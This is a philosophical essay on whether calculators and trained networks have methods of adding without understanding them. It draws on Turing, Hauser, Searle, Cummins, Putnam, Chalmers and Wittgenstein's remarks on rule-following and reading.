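# Whether a computer can have a method it does not understand

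## What does it mean to say that a machine has a method?

A method is a series of steps for getting from a question to an answer. A child who does long division has a method, even if she doesn't know why it works. A pocket calculator gets sums right because engineers designed its circuits to do so. A language model, a computer system that produces text one piece at a time, can get them right although nobody wrote out the steps for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines have methods, or whether the methods belong only to the people who build, use and describe them. They also disagree about whether a computer could, like the child, have a method without understanding it. Some hold that if a thing understands nothing, its movements can match a method but it doesn't have one.

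### One function, three methods

Addition pairs 36 and 59 with 95, and 3 and 4 with 7. Mathematicians call any such pairing of inputs with outputs a function, which doesn't specify how to get from the inputs to the output. Marr (1982), writing about vision, used a cash register to separate two levels of description, the facts of addition and the way of working out a sum. The sum 36 + 59 equals 59 + 36 in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, but the best way to work it out depends a good deal on the numerals, and Roman ones make it hard.

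One way to add two numbers is to look up the sum in a table. Somebody numbers a hundred rows and a hundred columns from 0 to 99 and fills in all 10,000 sums. To add 36 and 59, you follow row 36 to column 59 and read off 95.

Most people learned to carry instead. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The answer is 95 again. This method still uses a table, but a small one with only the hundred sums of one digit with another.

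One can also add 36 and 59 by combining a rough size with an exact last digit. Rounding 59 to 60 gives a total of about 96. Rounding to the nearest ten, with fives going up, overshoots by at most five and undershoots by at most four, so the true total lies somewhere from 91 to 100. Separately, the last digits, 6 and 9, mean that the total ends in 5. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. No step carries a ten, and neither half of the procedure gives the answer alone. Researchers who looked inside a language model adding these two numbers found something similar.

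All three are algorithms, meaning methods whose every step is fully specified and needs no insight to carry out. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, also require that it always be plain what to do next and that the procedure reach its result in a finite number of steps. By their definition, a look-up table is an algorithm. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works over some range of cases but isn't guaranteed to work outside it. The rough-size procedure becomes a heuristic if both numbers are rounded. Rounding gives 40 + 60 = 100, but 95 and 105 both end in 5 and are equally close to 100, so the estimate can't settle which is right.

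For numbers below 100, the three methods compute the same function, so someone who sees only correct answers cannot tell them apart. But the table stops at 99, while carrying works for numbers of any length. The methods also produce different errors. A misprint in the table makes one sum wrong, while forgetting to carry gives 85 for 36 + 59 and a wrong answer whenever the units add up to more than nine. Misjudging the size of the sum could also give 85, so a single mistake is weak evidence of which method was used, though a long run of mistakes can be strong evidence.

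*Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) draws on the answers of 1,147 pupils, which contained 76 distinct systematic errors in subtraction. Researchers described these errors as small changes to the correct procedure. For instance, a pupil who has not learned to borrow from a zero may skip that step in 305 − 109 and write 206 instead of 196. VanLehn cautions that pupils who get stuck may patch the same incomplete procedure differently from one problem to the next, so a single faulty method that fits a page of answers may exist only in the marker's mind. The same could be true of a method inferred from a machine's answers.

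### Four relations to a method

Suppose that the method in question is carrying. A person or machine that adds can stand in several relations to it:

1. Its outputs agree with the outputs of carrying.
2. Its internal steps correspond to the steps of carrying. One state plays the part of the 15, another plays the part of the carried 1, and they bring about the answer in the right order.
3. It contains a representation of the method, such as a set of instructions, and this representation guides its steps.
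4. It can state the method, justify it, and adapt it to a new case.

Two people can get the same answers without using the same method. Someone who looks up every two-digit sum in a big table gets the same answers as someone who carries, but never carries. *Rule‐Following I*, a survey of the philosophical debate, points out that any actual stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Proudfoot and Copeland give the stock example of a planet. An algorithm can calculate the planet's path round a star, but nobody supposes that the planet runs the algorithm to determine its next position.

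It is harder for a machine's steps to correspond to those of a method. Marr observes that a child adding from right to left and the wires and transistors of a cash register may be running the same algorithm in very different materials. One can test for this by blocking whatever serves as the carried 1, which should make the answer to 36 + 59 drop from 95 to 85. It is difficult to decide how freely a system's states may be matched to an algorithm's steps. Proudfoot and Copeland note that it is hard to define "implementing an algorithm" so that some systems implement none, and that this has led some philosophers, including John Searle, to suspect it is trivially true that the brain implements an algorithm.

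A machine guided by a representation of its rules differs from one that merely conforms to rules. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine that carries a second machine's rules written inside it and consults them at each step to work out the second machine's moves. If those rules are replaced, it does different work. General-purpose computers descend from this idea, but a pocket calculator may do without it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that a calculator produces correct sums with no stored rules of arithmetic to consult; its circuitry simply conforms to them. A calculator that worked from a look-up table would contain and use explicit entries for sums, with no instruction among them for looking one up. Even Turing's machine reads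 its stored rules by a mechanism that consults no further rules.

A system might fluently describe carrying digits but add numbers in some other way, so being able to state and justify a method does not imply the other relations a system can have to it.

Much of the disagreement about machines is over which of these relations "having a method" requires. A cash register has a method if corresponding steps are enough, but not if justification is required. Requiring justification may also exclude a fair number of adults, who can't justify the procedures they follow.

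### Clerks, programs and training

In 1936 a computer was a person who calculated. Turing wanted to know which numbers anyone could calculate by finite means, so he asked what a clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, which Turing reduces to a single strip of squares. The stock of symbols is finite, and the clerk can take in only a limited number at once (nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 at a glance). What he does next depends only on the symbols in view and his "state of mind", and the possible states of mind are also finite in number. Turing then breaks the work into operations too simple to divide further. Each one changes a symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may also change the clerk's state of mind. A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can do the same work.

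Turing also offered a version that avoids states of mind. The clerk does one step at a sitting, writes a note of instructions, then leaves and forgets the work. When he comes back, he reads the note, does the next step and writes another note. The result of the calculation is the same. So a piece of paper can replace whatever the clerk's mind contributes from one step to the next, provided that somebody or something acts on what is written.

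*Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's comment on Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." It also quotes the logician Robin Gandy's observation that Turing's analysis makes no reference to calculating machines, which appear only as its result. This history supports two different conclusions. If the machine is a human clerk without everything that calculating does not need, then perhaps the machine does all that calculating consists in. Or perhaps the description fits the machine only because it was first a description of a person.

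Turing (1950) later described the clerk as following a book of rules with no authority to depart from it. He called the book a convenient fiction, because real human computers remember what to do. On this account, programming means asking a person how they do something and translating the answer into a table of instructions. A person wrote out the steps a programmed machine follows, so at least one person has known the method.

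A trained network is made differently. It is a system of adjustable numerical connections. A training program presents an example, say 36 + 59, compares the network's output with 95, shifts the numbers slightly to improve the output, and repeats this with a great many examples. Nobody supplies a rule for carrying. Proudfoot and Copeland describe a 1948 report in which Turing proposed randomly connected networks of simple neuron-like units, and held that suitable training could organise them to do any required job, given enough time and enough units. In 1950 Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

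Trained networks usually run on programmed computers, and people wrote the rules for multiplying and summing the connection strengths. Those rules are an algorithm for running the network, not a method of adding 36 and 59, because much the same rules could run a network that translated French. The contrast between programming and training also doesn't separate machines from people. VanLehn argues that pupils acquire arithmetic procedures mainly by generalising from worked examples, with the teacher's explanations guiding the generalisation, but concedes that this fails as a moment-by-moment account of lessons.

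### What there is to understand

Understanding a method can mean knowing how to do each step, what the steps are for, or why they work. A child adding 36 and 59 who gets 15 from 6 + 9, writes the 5 and carries the 1 knows how to do the steps. A child who can explain that carrying the 1 adds a ten to the tens column knows what that step is for. The step works because the digits stand for tens and ones, so 36 + 59 is (30 + 50) + (6 + 9), or 80 + 15, and the 15 is one more ten and 5 ones.

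VanLehn illustrates the difference between steps and purposes with gravy. A novice cook knows which ingredients go in and in what order. An expert also knows that certain steps make a thickener, and so can use cornstarch when the flour runs out, or trace lumps back to the step that caused them. Even so, many good cooks don't know why starch thickens a liquid. VanLehn therefore tested whether people understood the purposes of steps in arithmetic by asking them to adapt the procedures. Five adults, all competent at arithmetic, tried nine altered tasks, such as adding from left to right, or doing 53 − 26 by adding one to the 2 instead of taking one from the 5. One adult could do none of them and the rest could do some. VanLehn called the results equivocal, because those who succeeded may have already known the purposes or worked them out on the spot.

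In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) wrote of "rules without reasons" in mathematics teaching. One boy had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying, and then restoring as many decimal places as there were before. He used the same rule for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. His rule worked for multiplication, but he had no way to tell where it stopped working. Yet Skemp concedes that a pupil with a page of right answers does understand in one sense in which people use the word, and that people who know the reasons often work by rule alone because it is quicker.

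Turing's clerk needs to understand only how to carry out each step. So the claim that a computer does not understand its method could mean that it does not understand the method's purpose or the reasons behind it, which is also true of many schoolchildren and the methods they use. It could also make the much stronger claim that the computer does not understand even the individual steps.

### Representation, intentionality and the main positions

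A representation is an internal state that stands for something and, because it does, guides the system's behaviour. Spitzer uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not have that function, so it does not represent fire. A state can get this function from design, learning or natural selection. Spitzer argues that, by this standard, a calculator's circuitry tacitly represents how to add. That may be right, but the calculator never reads this representation, so it still differs from a machine that reads its instructions.

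Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief can be about dogs, and so can the word "dog" on a page, but the word is about dogs only because people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without getting this from something else.

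Philosophers disagree about the extent to which a machine can have a method. Wittgenstein tied following a rule to a human practice in which people use signs and can count as right or wrong, and he doubted that a mechanism alone could supply that. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is an ability shown in doing it, whereas intellectualists hold that it consists in knowing facts about how the thing is done. Searle's Chinese Room is a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes from it that handling symbols by their shapes never amounts to understanding them. Larry Hauser maintains that pocket calculators really do calculate. Dretske thought that a state could acquire a meaning of its own when learning gives it the function of carrying information. Dennett holds that competence can come without comprehension, and that a system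 has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a believer.

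## Does a pocket calculator calculate?

Most people would agree that pocket calculators add, subtract, multiply and divide. Most would also say that pocket calculators don't think. At a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1991, the philosopher Larry Hauser argued that it is hard to hold both opinions. He called his own calculator Cal and reasoned as follows:

- Calculating is thinking.
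- Cal calculates.
- So Cal thinks.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains Hauser's talk, comments by the computer scientist William Rapaport, and Hauser's reply. Hauser uses "thinking" to mean having any mental property, such as seeing, wanting or working out a sum, and "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic. A child doing sums in her head is surely thinking, so anyone who denies that Hauser's calculator, Cal, thinks will probably have to say that it doesn't really calculate. Whether Cal calculates also matters for whether machines have methods, because a thing that doesn't add has no method of adding.

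Hauser considers four things that Cal might lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. For each, he argues in much the same way that it can't be a requirement for calculating if people would fail it too, or if nobody could tell whether other people meet it. He also finds it ironic that critics now fault computers for lacking emotion and perception, which animals have, when philosophers once denied minds to animals because animals couldn't do things like arithmetic.

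### Consciousness and autonomy

Some hold that nothing really calculates unless it has inner experience. Hauser replies that nobody can observe anyone else's inner experience, so if we used it to decide who can calculate, we ought to doubt whether our friends can, which we don't.

This reply is weaker than Hauser thinks. It may show that we don't check people for consciousness before crediting them with arithmetic, but perhaps we assume they are conscious because they have bodies and brains like ours, which Cal lacks. Consciousness could also be part of what calculating is even if we don't use it to recognize calculating, just as people recognized gold by its colour for thousands of years before anyone knew what made it gold. Still, anyone who raises the objection should give some reason to think that adding requires experience, and the objection as Hauser reports it doesn't include one.

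The weakest of the four objections is that computers lack autonomy because they can do only what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that people are any freer. Introspection lets each of us vouch only for himself, and without it we can't do even that. Rapaport adds that calculators do things nobody deliberately built into them. On many models you can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly, a trick that the instructions often leave out. Turing's clerk can't depart from his rulebook either, yet he is clearly calculating.

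### Do the numerals mean anything to Cal?

When Cal displays 11, the figure stands for eleven to whoever reads it, but Searle objects that it stands for nothing to Cal. Hauser suspects that this repeats the objection from consciousness, unless Searle can point to something publicly observable that Cal lacks. He prefers Fred Dretske's version, from the 1985 lecture "Machines and the Mental", because Dretske did point to something. As Hauser reads him, Dretske argues that computers lack causal connections between their signs and the things the signs stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can prompt a person to think "dog", but a computer may store the sentence "dogs are animals" without any dog ever having affected it.

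Hauser answers that such connections can be very thin. People blind from birth use colour words meaningfully, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant nothing to her because she was deaf and blind. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody can see or hear a number. Meaning two by "2" may require being able to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as in counting, but someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the number of times she carried in a long sum. Hauser thinks Cal does as well as she does if it can count key presses and the repetitions of its own internal loops.

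Rapaport wants to help but points out that Cal can't count key presses, because it is only a pocket calculator. He suggests other connections, between the digits on the keys and the internal states that serve as numbers, and between the + key and the operation of adding. Every calculator has these. But they connect symbols only to other states of the same device, and Rapaport admits that those states are arguably just more numerals, so someone who doubts that the "2" on the key means anything to Cal will have the same doubt about the circuit behind it.

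Counting key presses would not meet a stronger version of Dretske's objection. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), quotes the lecture's example of a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense means that marijuana is near. The same state makes the tail wag. Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase because, he says, the brain state explains the wagging but the fact that it means marijuana does not. This dog has plenty of contact with marijuana. If that isn't enough for the dog, a tally of key presses won't be enough for Cal. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, concludes that computers don't even add. They manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings.

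Beckermann replies that by this standard people don't respond to meanings either. Someone who shouted "Fire!" solely because of what a sign means would have to shout it at every sign with that meaning, including sentences in languages she had never learned. People actually respond to the meaning they have come to associate with a sign, and Beckermann thinks animals can do this too. He describes a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. If the owner starts ringing it for rain instead, the bell's meaning changes, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

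In Dretske's own bell example, someone who has learned that a doorbell rings when there is a visitor at the door reacts to the sound differently from someone who hasn't. Dretske took this as a case of meaning making a difference to behaviour. Beckermann notes that Hasso would then be such a case too. Cal would not, because the factory fixed its circuits and no experience with numbers has changed them since. (Dretske later built a theory of meaning on this kind of learning, and it suits trained networks better than calculators.) So Hauser hasn't shown that numerals mean anything to Cal. But a thing may be able to calculate even if numerals mean nothing to it.

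### How much else must it be able to do?

Hauser's pocket calculator, Cal, does only arithmetic. According to the objection from unity, an ability counts as mental only in something with enough other abilities connected to it. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do the same arithmetic by the same steps. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't because Sparky can also run other programs. Hauser asks how many other abilities a thing would need in order to calculate, which ones, and why. He proposes instead that it is enough that he could carry out Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if he did.

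Hauser's best reply is the argument about Sparky, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that other abilities matter. The proposed standard is less convincing. A person can work out a planet's path by hand, so by that standard planets seem to calculate too. Hauser needs a way to distinguish something that carries out a procedure from something that a procedure merely describes.

Rapaport accepts that Cal calculates and distinguishes two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. In the maximal sense, it must have most or all of them, roughly enough to pass the Turing test by conversing as a person would. Rapaport holds that Cal thinks in the minimal sense, but finds this no more astounding than saying that a thermostat has beliefs. Cal doesn't think in the maximal sense, because it can't set its own problems or interpret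 its answers, and it doesn't know what adding is.

Rapaport also wonders how simple a calculator could get. It might add only 2 and 3, or it might be just a piece of cardboard with the question 2 + 3 printed on the front and the answer on the back. He is tempted to say that the cardboard crosses a line, which he suggests separates physical devices that execute programs from static things such as reference books.

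Hauser denies that there are two senses here. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. His cat often wants to go out, even though it would fail the Turing test. He also rejects the view that the minimal claim is dull, since Searle and Dretske both deny the claim.

The two of them are partly arguing about how to use the word "think", but they agree that Cal calculates. The only reason Rapaport can think of to deny it is that the person using the calculator does the calculating, as with an abacus. The comparison is weak because someone has to move an abacus's beads at every step, whereas Cal gets from the last key press to the answer without further help.

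### What it takes to add

Numbers aren't physical things, so it is not obvious how a machine could do anything with them. Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics* (1989), starts from what an adding machine physically does, which is to turn sequences of key presses into displays. Call this pairing *g*. The machine adds if there is an interpretation *I*, a fixed way of reading key presses and displays as numbers, under which the display always comes out as the sum:

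*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*)

Here *x* is a sequence of key presses, *I*(*x*) is the pair of numbers it stands for, and *y* is the resulting display. If *x* is the sequence for 36 + 59, then *I*(*x*) is the pair 36 and 59, and *y* must be a display that reads as 95. The same must hold for any other sum someone might have entered. Cummins compares the arrangement to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span runs from key presses to display, the upper span runs from two numbers to their sum, and the towers are the interpretation that connects them.

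The interpretation needn't match what is printed on the keys. Suppose someone swaps the caps of the 2 and 3 keys. Pressing what looks like 2 + 4 now gives 7. We would say the keys had the wrong labels, and we could find out which key enters 3 by seeing which reading makes all the sums correct. An archaeologist who dug up an adding machine with unfamiliar markings could do the same. Cummins concludes that the machine represents numbers because it adds. If he is right, Dretske has the order wrong, and Cal's numerals don't have to mean anything to Cal before Cal can add.

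But if any interpretation will do, it is too easy to be an adding machine. One could claim that an adding machine also multiplies, if one reads each display as the product of the numbers entered. After 2 + 2 the display shows 4, and one reads it as 4. After 1 + 3 it also shows 4, but one has to read it as 3. The reader is ignoring the display and doing the multiplication himself. Cummins calls this cheating, because the machine has to do the work and the interpretation must be relatively trivial. He admits that he can't say exactly where the line falls. Most people would need to do some arithmetic to read the display of a machine that worked in base 3, and he doesn't want to rule such machines out.

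Adding in this sense doesn't require a method, since a system can get from input to output without computing anything, as a mousetrap does when it is tripped and snaps shut. For Cummins, a system computes when it executes a program, which means that the steps in the program's flow chart correspond to events in the system that cause one another in the right order. Ordinary adding machines do this, so on his account they have a method in the sense that their internal events match its steps.

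Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, is stricter about what the steps must be. He compares a device that works out 4 × 7 by adding up four sevens with one that finds 28 in a stored table. He argues that only the first device is a multiplier, because somebody had to work out the products before the table could exist. On his view, the second device computes how to look things up. This seems too strict, since most adults know 4 × 7 by heart and we don't say that they fail to multiply. Dietrich himself allows that we would say both devices multiply if we couldn't tell them apart.

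### The wall that runs WordStar

Cummins's account needs only that a suitable interpretation exists. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, argued that there is no computation without somebody to do the interpreting. Turing defined computation in terms of writing and erasing symbols such as 0 and 1, but the symbols in an electronic computer are just voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Other things could be treated the same way, and Searle collects proposals for computers made of water pipes, of trained pigeons, and of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but it has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits the materials that will work.

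Searle's first conclusion is that everything is a digital computer, since one can describe anything in 0s and 1s. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. On this view, a big enough wall is running every program.

Searle's other conclusion, which he considers deeper, is that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. Biologists discovered that hearts pump blood and that leaves photosynthesise, but nobody could discover that an object computes, because its states are symbols only if someone treats them as symbols. Similarly, we might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if someone used or regarded them as chairs. Searle separates this from his earlier Chinese Room argument, which took for granted that computers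 manipulate symbols, an assumption he now questions as well.

A common answer is that a complicated operation breaks down into simpler ones that need no interpreter. To multiply 6 by 8, a machine might add 6 repeatedly. To add, it might convert the numbers to binary. At the lowest level, it only changes 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s. Searle replies that this level also needs an interpreter, because nothing in the circuit makes a voltage a 1.

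Searle was arguing against the theory that the brain is a computer. He sees no such problem with the computers people buy in shops, because the users supply the interpretation. But he thinks such a machine "is not literally following any rules at all". A human clerk consciously follows the rules of a calculation, and this explains what the clerk writes down. The machine's behaviour is explained entirely by its electrical processes and the intentions of whoever programmed it.

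### Swapping the labels on a logic gate

Searle's point about symbols is easiest to see in a single logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up a calculator. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this example to argue that what a system computes always depends on an observer's choice of labels. Suppose a gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If we label high voltage 1 and low voltage 0, it is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, the same gate gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate.

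| Voltages in | Voltage out | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Gate | | AND | OR |

Swapping labels can also change which arithmetic operation a circuit performs. With the usual labels, a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers and drops any carry beyond the fourth digit turns 3 and 5 into 8. If 0 and 1 are swapped everywhere, the same circuit turns 3 and 5 into 9, and 2 and 2 into 5, because it now adds the two numbers and then adds 1. Both readings are simple, and in both the circuit does the computing, so Cummins's rule against cheating doesn't favour either. In a real calculator the circuit drives a display, and people already read its figures in one way.

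The choice of labels is limited, however. The gate gives one output for three of the four combinations of inputs and the other output for the fourth. Relabelling can't change that, even if we label each wire separately. So it can't turn the gate into an "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and so gives each output for two combinations. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly grants that the symbols people assign depend on observers, but argues for a computational structure that doesn't. It acknowledges that some readers may prefer to keep the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets.

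### Would a stricter definition help?

Hilary Putnam had published a proof in 1988 that bears on Searle's wall. As Shagrir states the result, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for passing between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical condition keeps changing, so at four successive moments it is in four different conditions, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If A stands for "r1 or r3" and B stands for "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any sequence of states.

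The rock contributes very little. An online essay, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "run" any program in the same way, with each number standing for one step. Whoever draws up the list of steps has already done the computing. Cummins complained of the same cheating in the adding machine that supposedly multiplied.

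Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's proof fails because its conditions for implementing an automaton are too weak. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right moves from other states and with other inputs. He also prefers automata whose states have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. Under these conditions, very few things implement any given automaton. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives multiplication as an example. Matching a device's states to one run of 3 × 3 = 9 isn't enough, because the device must also be able to give the right answers for other numbers. Pressing different keys on Cal can produce a different answer, but Putnam's labels for the rock cover only the run he used to make them.

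In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) makes a similar point about his own computer. Which program it is running depends on whether he has switched it on and which disk is in it, and these are facts about the machine. Knowing the program also lets us predict what the machine would do in other circumstances. The signal that starts his printer happens to travel east, but if he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still start it.

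Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that what would have happened should not count. He defends only a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a limited time any open system goes through the steps of a given program running on a given input. Bishop is interested in feelings, and it does seem strange that what someone feels now should depend on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. This dependence is not strange in arithmetic, because when we ask whether someone can add, we mostly want to know how she would answer other sums.

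A more serious difficulty comes from research on neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues and describes it as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. If any translation between an algorithm and a network is allowed, however complicated, then almost any algorithm can match almost any network, and the match can even cover what would happen if someone changed the network's states. So what-if conditions rule out Putnam's rock example, but the translation still needs limits. Cummins saw that need in adding machines but couldn't state the limits exactly. Shagrir adds that even under Chalmers's conditions one physical system may implement several automata at once, as the relabelled gate might suggest.

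Searle had already conceded that a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He mentions definitions that require causal relations among a program's states, a mechanism that people can program and control, and a place for the machine in the real world. But he thinks they don't help, because a physical state is a state of a program only if somebody gives it that role. He says the same of attempts to drop 0s and 1s and talk only about distinct physical states and the changes between them.

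This last reply is the least convincing part of his case. The gate's three-to-one pattern exists whether or not anyone gives it a role, and Searle accepts that we can discover patterns in nature with the same structure as a program. But he doesn't think that having the pattern amounts to computing. So he and Chalmers agree that the pattern is real, and their remaining disagreement is over whether computing also requires someone to use or interpret it.

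In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini tries to explain computation without counting walls as computers or relying on interpreters. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose job is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule that responds only to certain differences, such as the difference between high and low voltage. A pocket calculator has that job and a wall does not, so the account handles the wall well. It doesn't require the voltages to stand for anything, so the gate has a single physical rule, and AND and OR are two descriptions of it. But Cal has its job because people made it and use it for arithmetic, so Searle could fairly say that the account still depends on people.

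Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Searle is right about the labels 0 and 1 but wrong to speak of observers. Whether a calculator computes depends on its designers having assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electrical state, not on whether anyone is looking at it or what anyone now thinks. The designers could have made the opposite assignment, but given the one they made, there is an objective answer to whether the device is a computer and what it computes. Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency is a matter of fact, but only because some authorised person once made it so, and two countries could give the same design different values. Machines therefore literally compute, but computing is not intrinsic to them in the way that pumping blood is intrinsic to a heart.

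This fits how people talk about calculators better than Searle's view does, but it has an awkward consequence. An exact copy of Cal that came together by chance, with no designer, would not be a computer, even though it would go through the same physical steps from key presses to display and give the same answers. Preston's assignment would determine only whether those steps were steps in a calculation. By Cummins's standard the copy would add, since the archaeologist could still find a reading that made every sum correct.

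Searle and Dretske contrast the calculator, whose numerals have only the meaning people give them, with the person using it, whose thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejects the contrast. He describes a coin tester that was built for American drinks machines and goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Panama had quarter-balboas of the same size, weight and metal. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the tester for its machines, the state that used to mean a quarter now means a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a fake, although nothing inside the tester has changed. Dennett expects his opponents to agree about coin testers, but he applies the same rules of interpretation to people. If he is right, having borrowed meanings doesn't set Cal apart from the person pressing its keys.

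## Does a machine follow a rule, or only act in accord with one?

As Searle claimed, a calculator could add without following any rules. Acting in accord with a rule means doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. A driver whose engine dies at a red light acts in accord with the rule that she must stop. She follows the rule only if she stops because it requires her to, and then what she does can count as right or wrong by that rule. A calculator that shows 95 for 36 + 59 acts in accord with the rules of addition. Wittgenstein devoted much of his later work to what else following a rule involves, often using machines as examples.

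### A calculating machine that nobody made

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, his posthumously published notes, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines that one has come into existence by accident, and that someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks over them, and it produces the product of 25 and 20 (Part V, section 2, of the revised edition, which Raleigh cites in *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*; Part IV of the older edition). Wittgenstein answers that mathematics needs signs that people also use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics, and that without such uses there would be only a game with signs. For example, people use 25 × 20 = 500 to order chairs for 25 rows of 20.

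Preston would also deny that this machine calculates, but his reason would be that no designer assigned 0 and 1 to its states. Wittgenstein's reason is that its numerals have no use outside mathematics. They would gain one if villagers found the machine and began to price their sheep with it, even though nobody had designed it and nothing inside it had changed.

Wittgenstein (1953) describes a similar case about chess in *Philosophical Investigations*. Two people yell and stamp their feet, and a set of rules translates what they do into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game. The translation exists, as one may between Searle's wall and WordStar, but nobody treats the yells as moves.

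Having a human body is not enough either. Raleigh points to a note in which Wittgenstein describes a person trained as a calculating machine. This person reads through proofs in Bertrand Russell's logical system, nods after each correct step, and shakes his head and stops at a mistake, but may otherwise be an imbecile.

### Reading machines

The *Investigations* discusses reading in sections 156 to 171, and the discussion bears directly on methods without understanding. Wittgenstein defines reading as turning print into speech, speech into writing, or a score into music, and deliberately leaves out whether the reader understands any of it. He then asks what distinguishes someone who reads from someone who only makes the right sounds.

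Wittgenstein imagines people training creatures to serve as reading machines. At first a pupil makes noises at the sight of a word and is occasionally right by accident. Later he is right nearly every time, and the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first, unless somebody stipulates an answer, such as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones. The question would make sense for a device like a pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll, because we could say that it began to read once someone had connected certain parts by wires. For the pupil, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, whatever went on inside him.

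Trained networks learn like the pupil, but anyone with access can inspect their parts, as with the pianola. Wittgenstein considers the objection that we would find a "reading connection" in the pupil's brain if we knew more about brains. He replies that we are sure of this mainly because that form of explanation convinces us. That was fair in his day, but researchers can now look for such connections in networks, and sometimes find them. They would still have to identify the reading connection by its link with correct reading, so they would first need to know what counts as reading.

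The reader's experience does not settle the matter either. A man who memorises a Russian sentence and recites it while staring at the page is not reading, and he knows it. But a drug might make a fluent reader feel that he was reciting from memory while he read a text he had never seen, and most of us would still say he was reading.

Wittgenstein's most promising suggestion is that a reader *derives* the sounds from the letters. To illustrate this, he changes the task to copying print in handwriting, with a table that pairs each printed letter with a written one. The pupil shows that he is deriving his copy by consulting the table. If he always writes b for A, c for B, and so on, he is still using the table, only in an odd way. If he writes n for the first A, o for the next and p for the one after, there is still a rule, and Wittgenstein asks what distinguishes this pupil from one who writes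 at random. He concludes that "deriving" and "reading" each cover a family of cases, and that we judge by different criteria in different circumstances.

If he is right, people share no single inner process that reading or adding consists in, so it is a mistake to deny that a machine reads or adds because it lacks one. Finding a neat mechanism in the machine wouldn't prove that it does read or add, either.

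### The machine as a symbol

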